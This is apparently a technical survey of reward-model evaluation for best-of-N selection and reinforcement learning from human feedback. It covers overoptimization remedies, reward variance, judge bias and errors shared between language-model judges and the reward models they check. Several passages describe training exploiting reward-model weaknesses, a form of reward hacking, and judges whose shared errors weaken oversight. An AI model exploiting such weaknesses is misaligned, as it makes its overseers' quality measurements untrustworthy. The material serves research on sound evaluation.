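A developer can respond to errors among the highest-scored answers by sampling fewer candidates, selecting less strictly, or lowering the scores of suspicious answers (called pessimism). The table applies each approach to the example in which the top 1% of answers have a quality of 0.3, with 256 candidates available.

| Method | What it needs | Average quality with the defect | Average quality with a perfect reward model |
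|---|---|---|---|
| Plain best-of-N | Nothing extra | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Cap N at 12 | Labelled answers to find the cap | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Softer selection | Labelled answers to set the strength | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Pessimism that detects every faulty answer | A reliable sign of faulty answers | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first two remedies reduce output quality somewhat when the reward model is reliable, so using them everywhere is wasteful. Pessimism could do better than either, but only if the developer can tell which high scores to distrust.

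Gui and colleagues tested caps on the number of candidates, N, on prompts they had not used to choose the caps. Compared with using all 32 candidates, the caps raised correctness by an average of 0.9 points across the 65 cases. Nearly all of the gain came from the six failing cases, where it averaged 9.2 points. In most of those six, the best cap was one or two candidates, which meant barely using the reward model. A cap also saves computation, since the language model writes fewer answers.

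The developer can soften selection by drawing an answer at random, with higher-scored answers more likely to be chosen, instead of always returning the top-scored one. If an answer's rank is u, its probability of being chosen is proportional to e^(λu). Setting λ to 0 makes all answers equally likely, and very large values give ordinary best-of-N selection. The table above uses λ = 12.

Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, a method for choosing the strength of selection. Gui and colleagues borrowed its use of ranks but chose λ by measuring correctness directly on half of the prompts. The average gain was 0.7 points over all 65 cases and 9.2 points in the six failing ones, almost the same as with caps. Since both methods needed the same labels, the simpler cap seems preferable when computing is expensive.

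*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for softening. It derives upper limits on how far the selected answers can fall short of the best possible ones. For ordinary best-of-N selection, the limit depends on the reward model's largest error. For softer selection, it depends instead on an average that gives large errors extra weight, plus a term for sometimes passing over the top-scored answer. A smaller upper limit doesn't guarantee better results, however, because the actual shortfall may be far below the limit in both cases.

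They also tested softer selection on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, using a language model to judge harmlessness. With ArmoRM, a strong reward model for this purpose, harmlessness rose substantially as N increased. With a weaker reward model, plain selection got worse at large N, and softening reduced the decline. But harmlessness with the weaker model stayed between roughly 0.48 and 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model wasn't very useful at any setting.

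**Pessimism about unusual answers.** Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, limit how far the selected answers can drift from the language model's usual output. According to Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, this limit guarantees that quality doesn't fall as N grows, but it's too conservative and seldom beats ordinary selection with a well-chosen N. This is partly self-criticism, since Block worked on both papers.

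Yu and colleagues instead penalise individual answers that look unfamiliar. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike those it has seen, so its error serves as a warning:

adjusted score = reward model's score − w × prediction error

where w sets the size of the penalty. The method needs prompts and sampled answers but no labels, and computing the penalty costs about as much as computing the score. Yu and colleagues trained the network on answers to GSM8K problems and tested it with up to 512 candidates from Llama 3.2 3B. Each cell gives the percentage of correct picks at the best N, followed by the percentage at N = 512.

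| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K and produced a better result than the reward model's best without it. Yu and colleagues say the improvement continues at every N, but their figures show a fall of 1.5 points after the peak.

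On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar-looking answer worked best. The reward model, an older one from the OpenAssistant project, was evidently bad at identifying good answers on those tasks. Gui and colleagues found no comparable decline on GSM8K with newer reward models and a larger language model, so the size of the benefit probably depends on how bad the original reward model is.

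Part of the benefit may also come from formatting. The GSM8K prompts asked for the final number in a set format, and familiar-looking answers were more likely to use it. In one example, the reward model's top-ranked answer out of 1,000 was long and wrong, and it lacked the required ending. The penalty moved it to 996th. A penalty on unfamiliar answers could also lower the rank of an excellent but unusual answer, and a test on routine maths problems would seldom reveal this.

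**Conservative scoring with several reward models.** Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random starting points. They scored each answer by either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement, so an answer that only one model overrates no longer wins.

Neither method showed overoptimization up to N = 12,500, even when the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels. For reward models with 44 million parameters, the final gold score was about 30% higher than with a single reward model with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. Simply averaging the five scores still caused the gold score to decline with noisy labels, because one very high score can pull up the average.

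This approach needs no labels beyond the original training data, but every answer requires five scores instead of one. It also can't correct an error that all five reward models share. If annotators consistently favoured answers with convincing but dead links, all five models would learn to give those answers high scores, and even the lowest score would be too high.

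## What the agreement score predicts about training

Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores to change the language model so that it writes high-scoring answers more often, while best-of-N selection uses the same scores but leaves the language model unchanged. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on the size of the gaps between them, which the agreement score does not measure. Training experiments suggest that a reward model needs a minimum level of agreement to be useful, and that above that level, other properties matter more.

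### How training uses scores

Most algorithms repeat four steps:

1. Sample answers to a prompt from the language model.
2. Score them with the reward model.
3. Subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the average score for that prompt.
4. Raise the probability of answers above the baseline and lower the probability of those below it, in proportion to the difference.

PPO trains a second network to estimate the baseline. GRPO uses the average score of all the sampled answers to the prompt, and a similar algorithm called RLOO compares each answer's score with the average of the others.

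In the ice example, best-of-four selection always returns B, which is no better than a random pick. Training makes both A and B more likely, because the four scores average 0.95 and A is 1.15 above that baseline and B 1.45 above it. Suppose each answer starts with a probability of 25% and training reaches the ideal solution, which multiplies each probability by e^(score/β) and rescales. With β = 1, A ends up at 39% and B at 53%, and the average rating rises from 0.60 to 0.71. With a much weaker penalty for drifting (a much smaller β), almost all of the probability moves to B and the average rating falls back to 0.60.

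Dividing all four scores by 10 changes neither the agreement score nor the selected answer. But with β still at 1, training now raises the average rating only to 0.62.

The general rule comes from differentiating average quality with respect to 1/β, starting from the untrained model:

initial rate of improvement = Cov(score, quality) = r × σ_S × σ_O

Here r is the within-prompt correlation, and σ_S and σ_O are the standard deviations of score and quality among the model's answers to the prompt. Under the normal model, the gain from best-of-N selection also depends on r and σ_O, but σ_S cancels out.

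### Reward variance and the speed of training

Razin and colleagues call σ_S² the reward variance:

reward variance = average of (r(x, y) − average score for x)², over the answers y that the language model writes to prompt x

The variance of the reward model's scores equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independently sampled answers. In the ice example, the variance is 1.91, and dividing the scores by 10 reduces it to 0.019.

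To compare reward models on a common scale, Razin and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 500 prompts and divided each model's scores by their standard deviation across all 5,000 answers. The average reward variance is then the share of the variance in scores that lies within prompts. A value of 0.63 means that 63% of the variance is between answers to the same prompt and the other 37% is between prompts.

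Their main theorem gives a minimum for the time t that training needs to raise average quality by a fixed amount:

t ≥ C / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

The proof has three main steps:

1. The gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, is an average over answers of (score − average score) × (the change that makes that answer more likely).
2. If all the likely answers have nearly equal scores, the first factor is close to zero and so is the gradient.
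3. A small gradient could still grow quickly, but the rates at which it changes are small too, so the model stays near its starting point for a long time.

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum time by a factor of 10. The theorem can't predict actual training times, because C is extremely small. C contains the factor 1/(8L²), where L is the maximum answer length in tokens (words or parts of words). For a maximum of 512 tokens, this factor is about one two-millionth.

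### A perfect ranking that trains slowly

Razin and colleagues also prove that a language model can learn much more slowly from a reward model with perfect agreement than from one that gets almost every pair wrong. New scores for the ice answers illustrate the construction.

| Answer | Teachers' rating | Perfect order, tiny gaps | Best answer far ahead, rest reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.04 | 3.0 |
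| B | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Agreement score | | 100% | 50% |
| Average rating after training (β = 1) | | 0.60 | 0.84 |

The second reward model correctly orders only the pairs that contain the best answer, so its agreement score approaches zero as the number of answers grows. With 1,000 answers, it correctly orders 0.2% of all pairs. It still trains the language model quickly, as long as the language model sometimes writes the best answer.

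The proof assumes that the probability of each answer can be adjusted separately, which isn't true of a real network. A more general version covers almost any two agreement scores, so at nearly every level of agreement, training is fast with some reward models and slow with others. In best-of-N selection, by contrast, a perfect ranking is always optimal.

Multiplying the tiny scores by 100 may not help. Razin and colleagues warn that it also amplifies the noise from estimating the gradient with a few sampled answers, and rescaling didn't change their results in preliminary tests. The choice of algorithm may matter more. The original version of GRPO divides each prompt's score differences by their standard deviation, which would remove most of the first reward model's disadvantage in the table.

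### Experiments with six reward models

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM's scores as the measure of true quality. They trained five reward models on preference pairs that ArmoRM had labelled. The training sets differed in how many prompts had answers from Pythia-2.8B, the language model they planned to train, rather than from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made a sixth reward model by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which kept the answers in the same order but almost eliminated the gaps between their scores.

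| Reward model | Reward variance | Agreement on Pythia's answers | Agreement on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with shrunken gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

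The version with shrunken gaps improved quality significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Even training on ArmoRM's own scores improved quality more slowly at first than training on one of its imitators. The imitator's advantage didn't last, because quality levelled off sooner with the imitators and could eventually fall. Accurate reward models also reached a given quality with less drift from the original language model.

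The researchers ran four versions of the experiment. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the gain in true quality after one epoch of training.

| Language model and source of true quality | Reward variance | Agreement on the model's own answers | Average of variance and agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, ArmoRM | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B, ArmoRM | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
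| Pythia-1B first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, ArmoRM | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, GRM | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

The last column averages variance with agreement on both kinds of answers. It has the highest correlation in every row, as expected if training needs both a good ranking and clear gaps. But each correlation comes from only six reward models, and of the correlations for variance alone, only the 0.83 is statistically significant. The correlations in the third row are probably low because the reward models in that version had similar variances.

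The negative correlation for agreement in the first row is mostly due to the altered version of ArmoRM, which has perfect agreement and the smallest gaps. Among the other five reward models, variance and agreement on Pythia's answers have a correlation of 0.999. The experiment therefore shows that a perfect ranking isn't enough for effective training, but not whether gaps or ranking made some of those five models better than others.

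The covariance rule also doesn't fully explain the results. Using the normal model's formula to convert agreement to r gives the best imitator an r × σ_S of about 0.38, compared with 0.51 for ArmoRM itself, so by this rule ArmoRM should have been faster from the start. A real network changes the probabilities of many answers at once, so some scoring patterns may be easier to learn than others.

*p1* (2026) provides related evidence from optimising a language model's system prompt, its standing instructions, instead of the model itself. Scores can vary because some prompts are better or because the same prompt produces different answers by chance. On ten problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, improvement in the training reward rose linearly with the variance caused by differences between prompts. Training on a single problem with enough variance produced an improvement, but training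 on a full set of AIME problems did not.

### Why different language models need different reward models

Reward variance depends on which answers the language model writes. Suppose a worked example and an analogy are both excellent answers to a prompt, but one reward model gives a high score only to the worked example and another only to the analogy. A language model that often writes worked examples but almost never writes analogies gets nearly identical scores from the second reward model, so it learns very slowly. The second reward model is better for a language model that often writes analogies but almost never writes worked examples. Razin and colleagues prove that in such cases the difference in training time can be arbitrarily large.

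They then trained six language models with four public reward models. The table lists the gain in quality as measured by ArmoRM, with each reward model's RewardBench score in the heading.

| Language model | GRM-Llama (90.9) | GRM-Gemma (88.4) | RM-Tulu (74.5) | RM-Gemma (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
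| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model varies, but the one with the highest RewardBench score comes first in four of the six rows. RM-Gemma, which has the lowest RewardBench score, never comes first and is last in four. It had the highest reward variance for every language model, and the scores it gave rose the most during training. But its agreement on the language models' answers was 64–68%, compared with 70–76% for the others, so much of the rise didn't reflect better answers.

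Many of the gaps between the other three are no larger than the variation between runs. The gaps also depend on the training algorithm. RM-Tulu had a clear lead on Llama-3.2-1B with RLOO, but it disappeared with GRPO.

### PPO with 17 reward models

Malik and colleagues compared scores on RewardBench 2 with the results of PPO training. They started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the language model they had used in their best-of-N test, and trained it with 17 reward models. They averaged its results on nine tasks. The model scored 54.1 before this training. A version trained directly on the preference data, without a reward model, scored 60.3.

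Reward models with low benchmark scores generally gave worse training results. But among reward models with a similar origin to the language model, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought it to about the same level as the version trained without a reward model. Within that range, a higher score made little difference to training, although the benchmark predicted best-of-N results well.

Results were much worse when the reward model and the language model had different origins. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often failed to improve the Tulu model, despite some of the highest scores on RewardBench 2. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu model come from the same base model and differ only in their later training. Results also fell when the reward model was trained only on Skywork's preference data while PPO used Tulu prompts. Weakening the penalty for drift didn't eliminate the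 difference.

Malik and colleagues don't establish why origin matters so much, and it may not matter in every setup. None of the four public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested was built on Pythia, yet all four improved both Pythia models. However, Razin and colleagues measured success with another reward model, while Malik and colleagues used benchmark tasks.

The plateau may also be partly due to how the researchers measured success. They reported the best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from several training settings, which can hide the fact that a reward model works only briefly or needs careful tuning. They also tested only reward models that divide text into tokens the same way Tulu does. They recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own language model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

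### PPE and human votes on trained models

Frick and colleagues designed PPE to find out which measures of a reward model predict what people think of the language model trained with it. One part contains 16,038 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, with votes from 6,120 people on responses from 20 language models. The other contains 2,555 prompts whose answers can be checked, with 32 sampled responses to each prompt.

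The comparison covered twelve metrics. The seven that use human votes include the plain agreement score, the rank correlation between the reward model's ordering of the 20 language models and the human ordering, and measures of overconfidence. The five that use correctness include agreement on pairs of right and wrong answers, the best result at any number of candidates up to 32, and the result with all 32.

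They then used nine reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The top-scored answer became the "chosen" one, and an answer from a randomly drawn rank became the "rejected" one. They trained a copy of the language model on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no scores during training. In September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 blind votes on the nine trained models and, for comparison, three models without this training.

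The table combines the resulting ratings with figures for hard prompts from *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a blog post by Frick, Li and colleagues about the same study.

| Reward model | Agreement with human votes | Rank correlation over 20 language models | Arena rating after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
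| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| No further training | | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The ratings have a margin of error of about 10 points. The 44-point gap between first and last means people would prefer the best model's answer to the worst one's about 56% of the time.

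Plain agreement with human votes was the best predictor of the twelve. Frick and colleagues put PPE's overall correlation with the ratings at 0.77. A reward model's ability to rank whole language models had almost no predictive value. Skywork-Gemma-27B ranked the 20 models best but had the lowest agreement on individual pairs, and training with it produced no gain. It also led RewardBench in October 2024. Among these nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results.

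Agreement in a reward model's weakest categories predicted training results slightly better than its average agreement did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any category. Among the correctness metrics, agreement on maths problems was especially informative.

With only nine reward models, a measured correlation of 0.77 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. In the table, the correlation between agreement and rating is 0.71, but it falls to 0.28 without the two Athene models, so the result depends heavily on two closely related reward models. Several of the researchers had helped develop Athene, though blind voting protects the ratings from bias.

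PPE's human data also had an advantage over the other tests, because its labels and the final ratings both came from Chatbot Arena's visitors. If those visitors tend to prefer a certain style, a reward model that has learned that preference will do well on both. When the researchers adjusted the ratings for style, the human-preference metrics became slightly less predictive, while the correctness metrics did not.

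### How the findings fit together

The three studies used reward model scores in different ways. In the PPE experiment, each "chosen" answer was the highest-scoring of 16, and how far it outscored the others had no effect on training. Reward variance therefore couldn't matter, so it makes sense that a measure of ranking predicted the results. RLOO and PPO use the gaps between scores, so two reward models that rank answers equally well can produce different results.

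The studies also covered reward models of different ranges of quality. Agreement predicted PPO results fairly well in the study by Wen and colleagues, which included some deliberately damaged reward models. The weakest reward models in the studies by Malik and Razin also tended to give poor results. Low agreement is therefore a good reason to reject a reward model. Above some minimum, the size of the gaps, how well the reward model matches the language model, and the choice of training prompts can matter more than further gains in agreement. This minimum has no single value. The 49.8 on RewardBench 2 comes from one language model and one algorithm, and PPE's results suggest that agreement can still distinguish between good reward models if the test closely resembles the final use.

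Reward variance includes differences in score between equally good answers, which training can exploit, so higher variance isn't always better. Good selection doesn't guarantee good training either. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* used several reward models to guide Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and graded its answers with a larger reward model. Three of the simpler guiding models performed similarly in best-of-N selection, but answer quality fell quickly during PPO with two of them.

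Part of the reason is that training changes the answers the reward model has to score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 statistical review with the same title as Lambert's textbook, points out that accurate predictions on the original answers don't guarantee good behaviour on the new ones. An agreement score measured before training can't reflect errors on answers the language model has not yet learned to write.

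## Testing a reward model before it selects outputs

A developer can run best-of-N selection on a sample of prompts and measure the quality of the picks directly. This costs more than a test on preference pairs because someone or something has to label every candidate. The test has six steps:

1. Draw prompts at random from the kind that users send, and sample N answers to each from the language model that will be deployed, with the same instructions and settings.
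2. Label every answer's quality, using a source that is independent of the reward model and can't see its scores.
3. Check that answers to the same prompt differ in quality.
4. Let the reward model pick an answer to each prompt, and compute the recovery.
5. If recovery is low, look for the cause. Tie-aware agreement shows how much equal scores contribute, and comparing the few highest-scored answers with the average reveals faults in the upper tail.
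6. Choose N on some of the prompts and confirm the choice on the rest.

### A test with 500 prompts

Suppose a language model writes 16 answers to each of 500 maths problems, and a program marks all 8,000. Half of the answers are right, so picking one at random for each problem would score about 50%. The reward model picks a right answer on 62% of problems. Perfect picks would score 80%, because only 80% of problems have at least one right answer.

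recovery = (62 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 40%

The uncertainty in this estimate can be calculated from the gain on each problem, which is the pick's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the share of that problem's 16 answers that are right. These gains average 0.12. If their standard deviation is 0.4, the standard error across 500 problems is 0.4/√500, or 0.018, and the 95% interval for the average gain is 12 ± 3.5 points. Dividing by the 30 points available gives a recovery of 40% ± 12 points.

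The calculation uses 500 prompts rather than 8,000 answers because answers to the same prompt share its difficulty. For the same reason, Landesberg computes intervals by resampling whole prompts 1,000 times and recalculating recovery each time. Resampling also accounts for uncertainty in the 30 points, which the shortcut above treats as exact. With labels on about 490 prompts, Landesberg's interval was only plus or minus six points. Those labels were quality scores between 0 and 1, which probably vary less than right-or-wrong marks. The estimate also used the judge's scores on unlabelled prompts.

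A difference between 40% and 50% recovery is only three points of correctness here, so detecting it takes more prompts.

| Goal | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| An interval of 10 points either way | 680 |
| An 80% chance of showing that a reward model with 40% recovery falls short of 50% | 1,400 |
| An 80% chance of telling two reward models apart on the same prompts | 1,700 |
| The same, with different prompts for each reward model | 2,800 each |

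The number in the first row is (1.96 × 0.4 / 0.03)². The other rows use 2.8 instead of 1.96, which gives an 80% chance of a significant result. The third row assumes that one reward model picks a right answer and the other a wrong one on 20% of prompts. If this happens on only 10% of prompts, about 900 prompts are enough. A test with 500 prompts can therefore show that selection helps, but it will often fail to identify the better of two decent reward models.

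In Landesberg's simulation, labeling only the prompts with close top scores gave a less precise estimate than labeling randomly chosen prompts. The variance was 20% higher when a quarter of the prompts had labels and twice as high when half did. Close scores were a poor guide to which prompts had answers of widely varying quality.

### Prompts on which no reward model can help

If all 16 answers to a prompt are right, or all are wrong, the choice of answer doesn't affect the result. In the example, 100 problems have no right answer. If another 75 have only right answers, the choice matters on the remaining 325. On those, a random pick is right 54% of the time and the reward model's pick 72% of the time, while a perfect pick is always right. Recovery is still 40%, but the gain is 18 points instead of the 12 that users would experience across all the problems.

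With a stronger language model, selection may have little room to improve accuracy. Suppose all 16 answers are right on 450 problems, all are wrong on 10, and 12 are right on each of the other 40. Random picks score 96% and perfect picks 98%, so even an excellent reward model can add only two points. Because the result depends on just 40 problems, the interval for recovery is more than 50 points either way. A small gain in such a test doesn't show how well the reward model would select among answers that differ more. The developer needs harder prompts, or may not need selection at all.

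When Frick and colleagues built PPE, they discarded every prompt whose answers were all right or all wrong, and most prompts whose answers were nearly all right or nearly all wrong. This saves effort when comparing reward models, but it changes what the test measures. A prompt with one right answer in 16 leaves the most room for improvement over a random pick (94 points), although that one answer may be a lucky guess.

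Errors in graded labels can suggest room for improvement where there is none. If 16 answers are equally good and each label has random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the answer with the highest label will appear about 0.18 better than average. Recovery will then be close to zero, even though no improvement was possible. Labelling each answer twice solves this, because the first label can be used to pick the best answer and the second to measure its quality.

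### Choosing N and confirming it

One pool of 16 answers gives results for every smaller N without further labelling. Sort the answers from lowest to highest score. The answer in position j is the pick from a random subset of N answers with probability

C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(16, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With N = 4, the top-scored answer is the pick 25% of the time, the second 20% and the third 16%. Gui and colleagues calculate their curves exactly in this way, averaging over tied answers. The pool should be at least as large as the biggest N under consideration, because quality can still decline beyond it.

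The best measured result among several values of N tends to be too high, because it is partly due to luck. If five values of N were equally good and their measured results had independent errors of 1.8 points, the highest would look about two points better than it is. Real errors are correlated across N, which reduces this bias. Testing the chosen N on held-back prompts, as Gui and colleagues did with their caps, avoids it. With 250 prompts in each half, the interval for recovery widens to about 17 points either way, but swapping the halves and averaging the two results regains most of the lost precision.

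### Where the reference labels come from

| Source | Cost of 8,000 labels | Prompts it covers | Errors in common with the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Very low once the check exists | Maths, code, formatting rules | Few |
| People | About 270 hours at two minutes each | Nearly all | Some, if similar people labelled its training data |
| Stronger judge | A few hundred dollars at 2023 prices | Nearly all | Possibly many |

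The price for a judge comes from *JudgeLM* (2023), which spent about $4,000 on 100,000 judgments from GPT-4, or four cents each.

A program is the best source of labels where one exists. Frick and colleagues avoided using judges because they could introduce bias. People can evaluate almost anything, but their labels are harder to reproduce. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts evaluate answers to business decisions, warns that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that extending the results to newer models becomes impractical once the original experts are unavailable. *RMB* also notes that developers must pay for outside labels again whenever the reward model or the language model changes.

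A developer can label only the reward model's pick and one random answer per prompt, which takes 1,000 human labels instead of 8,000. This measures the gain but not the recovery, because nobody knows which answer was best. In the example, the interval for the gain widens from 3.5 points to at most 5, which is still narrow enough to show that a 12-point gain is real.

Language model judges are the cheapest way to label answers to open-ended prompts. For its test set, *RMB* used GPT-4 to score answers on a five-point scale. On a sample of 200 pairs, people agreed with the resulting labels 75% of the time for helpfulness and 78% for harmlessness, about as often as people agree with each other.

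### When the judge and the reward model make the same mistakes

A judge's random mistakes and the mistakes it shares with the reward model distort the result in opposite directions. Suppose a judge approves 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. In the third row below, it instead approves half of the wrong answers the reward model picks, because the same features mislead both.

| Labels | Random picks | Reward model's picks | Perfect picks | Recovery |
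|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 62% | 80% | 40% |
| Judge with unrelated errors | 50% | 59.6% | 96% | 21% |
| Judge with shared errors | 51% | 74.8% | 98% | 51% |

Unrelated errors make the reward model look worse, mostly because the judge approves at least one answer on most of the problems where every answer is wrong. This assumes the judge evaluates each answer independently. The effect is smaller if the wrong answers all repeat one mistake. Shared errors double the apparent gain, from 12 points to 24.

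Most evidence on shared errors concerns judges that grade language models, but reward models are usually built from language models too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even across companies.

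*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) tested nine judges on marking free-text answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate (51% against 41% on the multiple-choice version). Choosing a judge from another company therefore reduces the risk of shared errors but doesn't remove it.

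Judges and reward models probably share some errors caused by answer length. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes that earlier research found both favour longer answers. But *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found no length bias in a Skywork model, though it did find it in three other judges.

When labels favour longer answers, a test against them can't show whether a preference for long answers is a fault. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) corrected a judge for length and tested it on Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 had ranked seven answers to each prompt. The correction reduced the share of GPT-4's top two answers that the judge found from 58% to 52%. GPT-4's rankings favoured longer answers, so the correction may have removed either useful information or a bias that both models had. Human labels don't always resolve this ambiguity, because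 the same correction also worsened the judge's results on a set of summaries whose human scores rose with length.

Simple instructions can reduce some biases, but only those the developer already knows about. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), describing authority bias in the prompt raised one judge's accuracy on a test of that bias from 51% to 75%. Adding more judges may not remove bias, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that all the judges make, and according to *CARE* (2026), the biases of several judges can compound.

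The most direct safeguard is to check some of the judge's labels by hand, separately for the reward model's picks and for other answers. In the example, 130 picks would include about 50 wrong ones, enough to tell whether the judge approves 10% of the wrong answers or half. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's error rates into the estimate. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the reward model's, each point of true gain appears as 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points, so dividing the measured 9.6 by 0.8 gives the correct 12. For the judge that shares the reward model's errors, the same correction would wrongly give 30 points, because that judge's error rate on the picks differs from the rate the correction assumes.

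### Judging answers from a stronger model

The deployed language model may be better than any available judge, especially after a reward model selects among its outputs. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can then rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. One reward model picks the correct answer to all of those questions and to another 5% of the set, while a second picks the correct answer to all of them and to another 15%. The first agrees with the judge on 95% of questions (80% where both are right and 15% where both are wrong), and the second on only 85%. The second reward model therefore gets a lower score if the judge's answers serve as the labels, even though it is more accurate.

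A high agreement rate doesn't rule out a large bias. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge labels a share a of answers correctly, its estimate of a model's score can be off by up to 1 − a in either direction. If a judge labels 85% of the picks correctly and 62% of the picks are actually right, the estimated score could be anywhere from 47% to 77%. The possible error of 15 points is larger than the 12-point gain the test is meant to measure.

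Combining many judge labels with a few trusted ones removes the bias:

estimate = (judge's average on the prompts without trusted labels) + (average of trusted label − judge's label on the prompts with both)

If the trusted labels cover a random sample of prompts, the second term corrects the judge's average error, including errors it shares with the reward model. With the best weighting and a very large number of judge labels, n trusted labels are as informative as n/(1 − ρ²) trusted labels used alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the trusted ones. For example, with a correlation of 0.6, 500 trusted labels are as informative as about 780 used alone.

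Dorner and colleagues prove that this multiplier can't exceed two when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. In that case, a developer needs at least 250 trusted labels to measure the picks' correctness as precisely as 500 would alone, however many labels the judge supplies. In their experiments, the multiplier rarely exceeded two, and only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

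### When the agreement score is enough

The agreement score is an efficient way to discard weak reward models. With 200 pairs of the deployed model's answers, its 95% interval extends about seven points either way, so a reward model that scores 55% is very unlikely to have a true score of 70%. Under the normal model, those scores correspond to recoveries of 16% and 59%, so the agreement test can detect a large difference with a small fraction of the labels. Public benchmarks can also help with a first selection. *RMB* found that its scores correlated positively with best-of-N results on other tests, and that the correlation was stronger for its questions with several answers than for its pairs.

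The direct test is more useful when the remaining reward models have similar agreement scores, when N is large, or when the developer is deciding whether to use selection at all. It requires few resources if a program can label the answers. Generating 8,000 answers takes about as much computing as serving 500 user requests with N = 16, and the same labels can be used to test every reward model on the shortlist. If people must label the answers, a developer can start with the 1,000-label version and label the full pool only if the choice of reward model or N depends on it.
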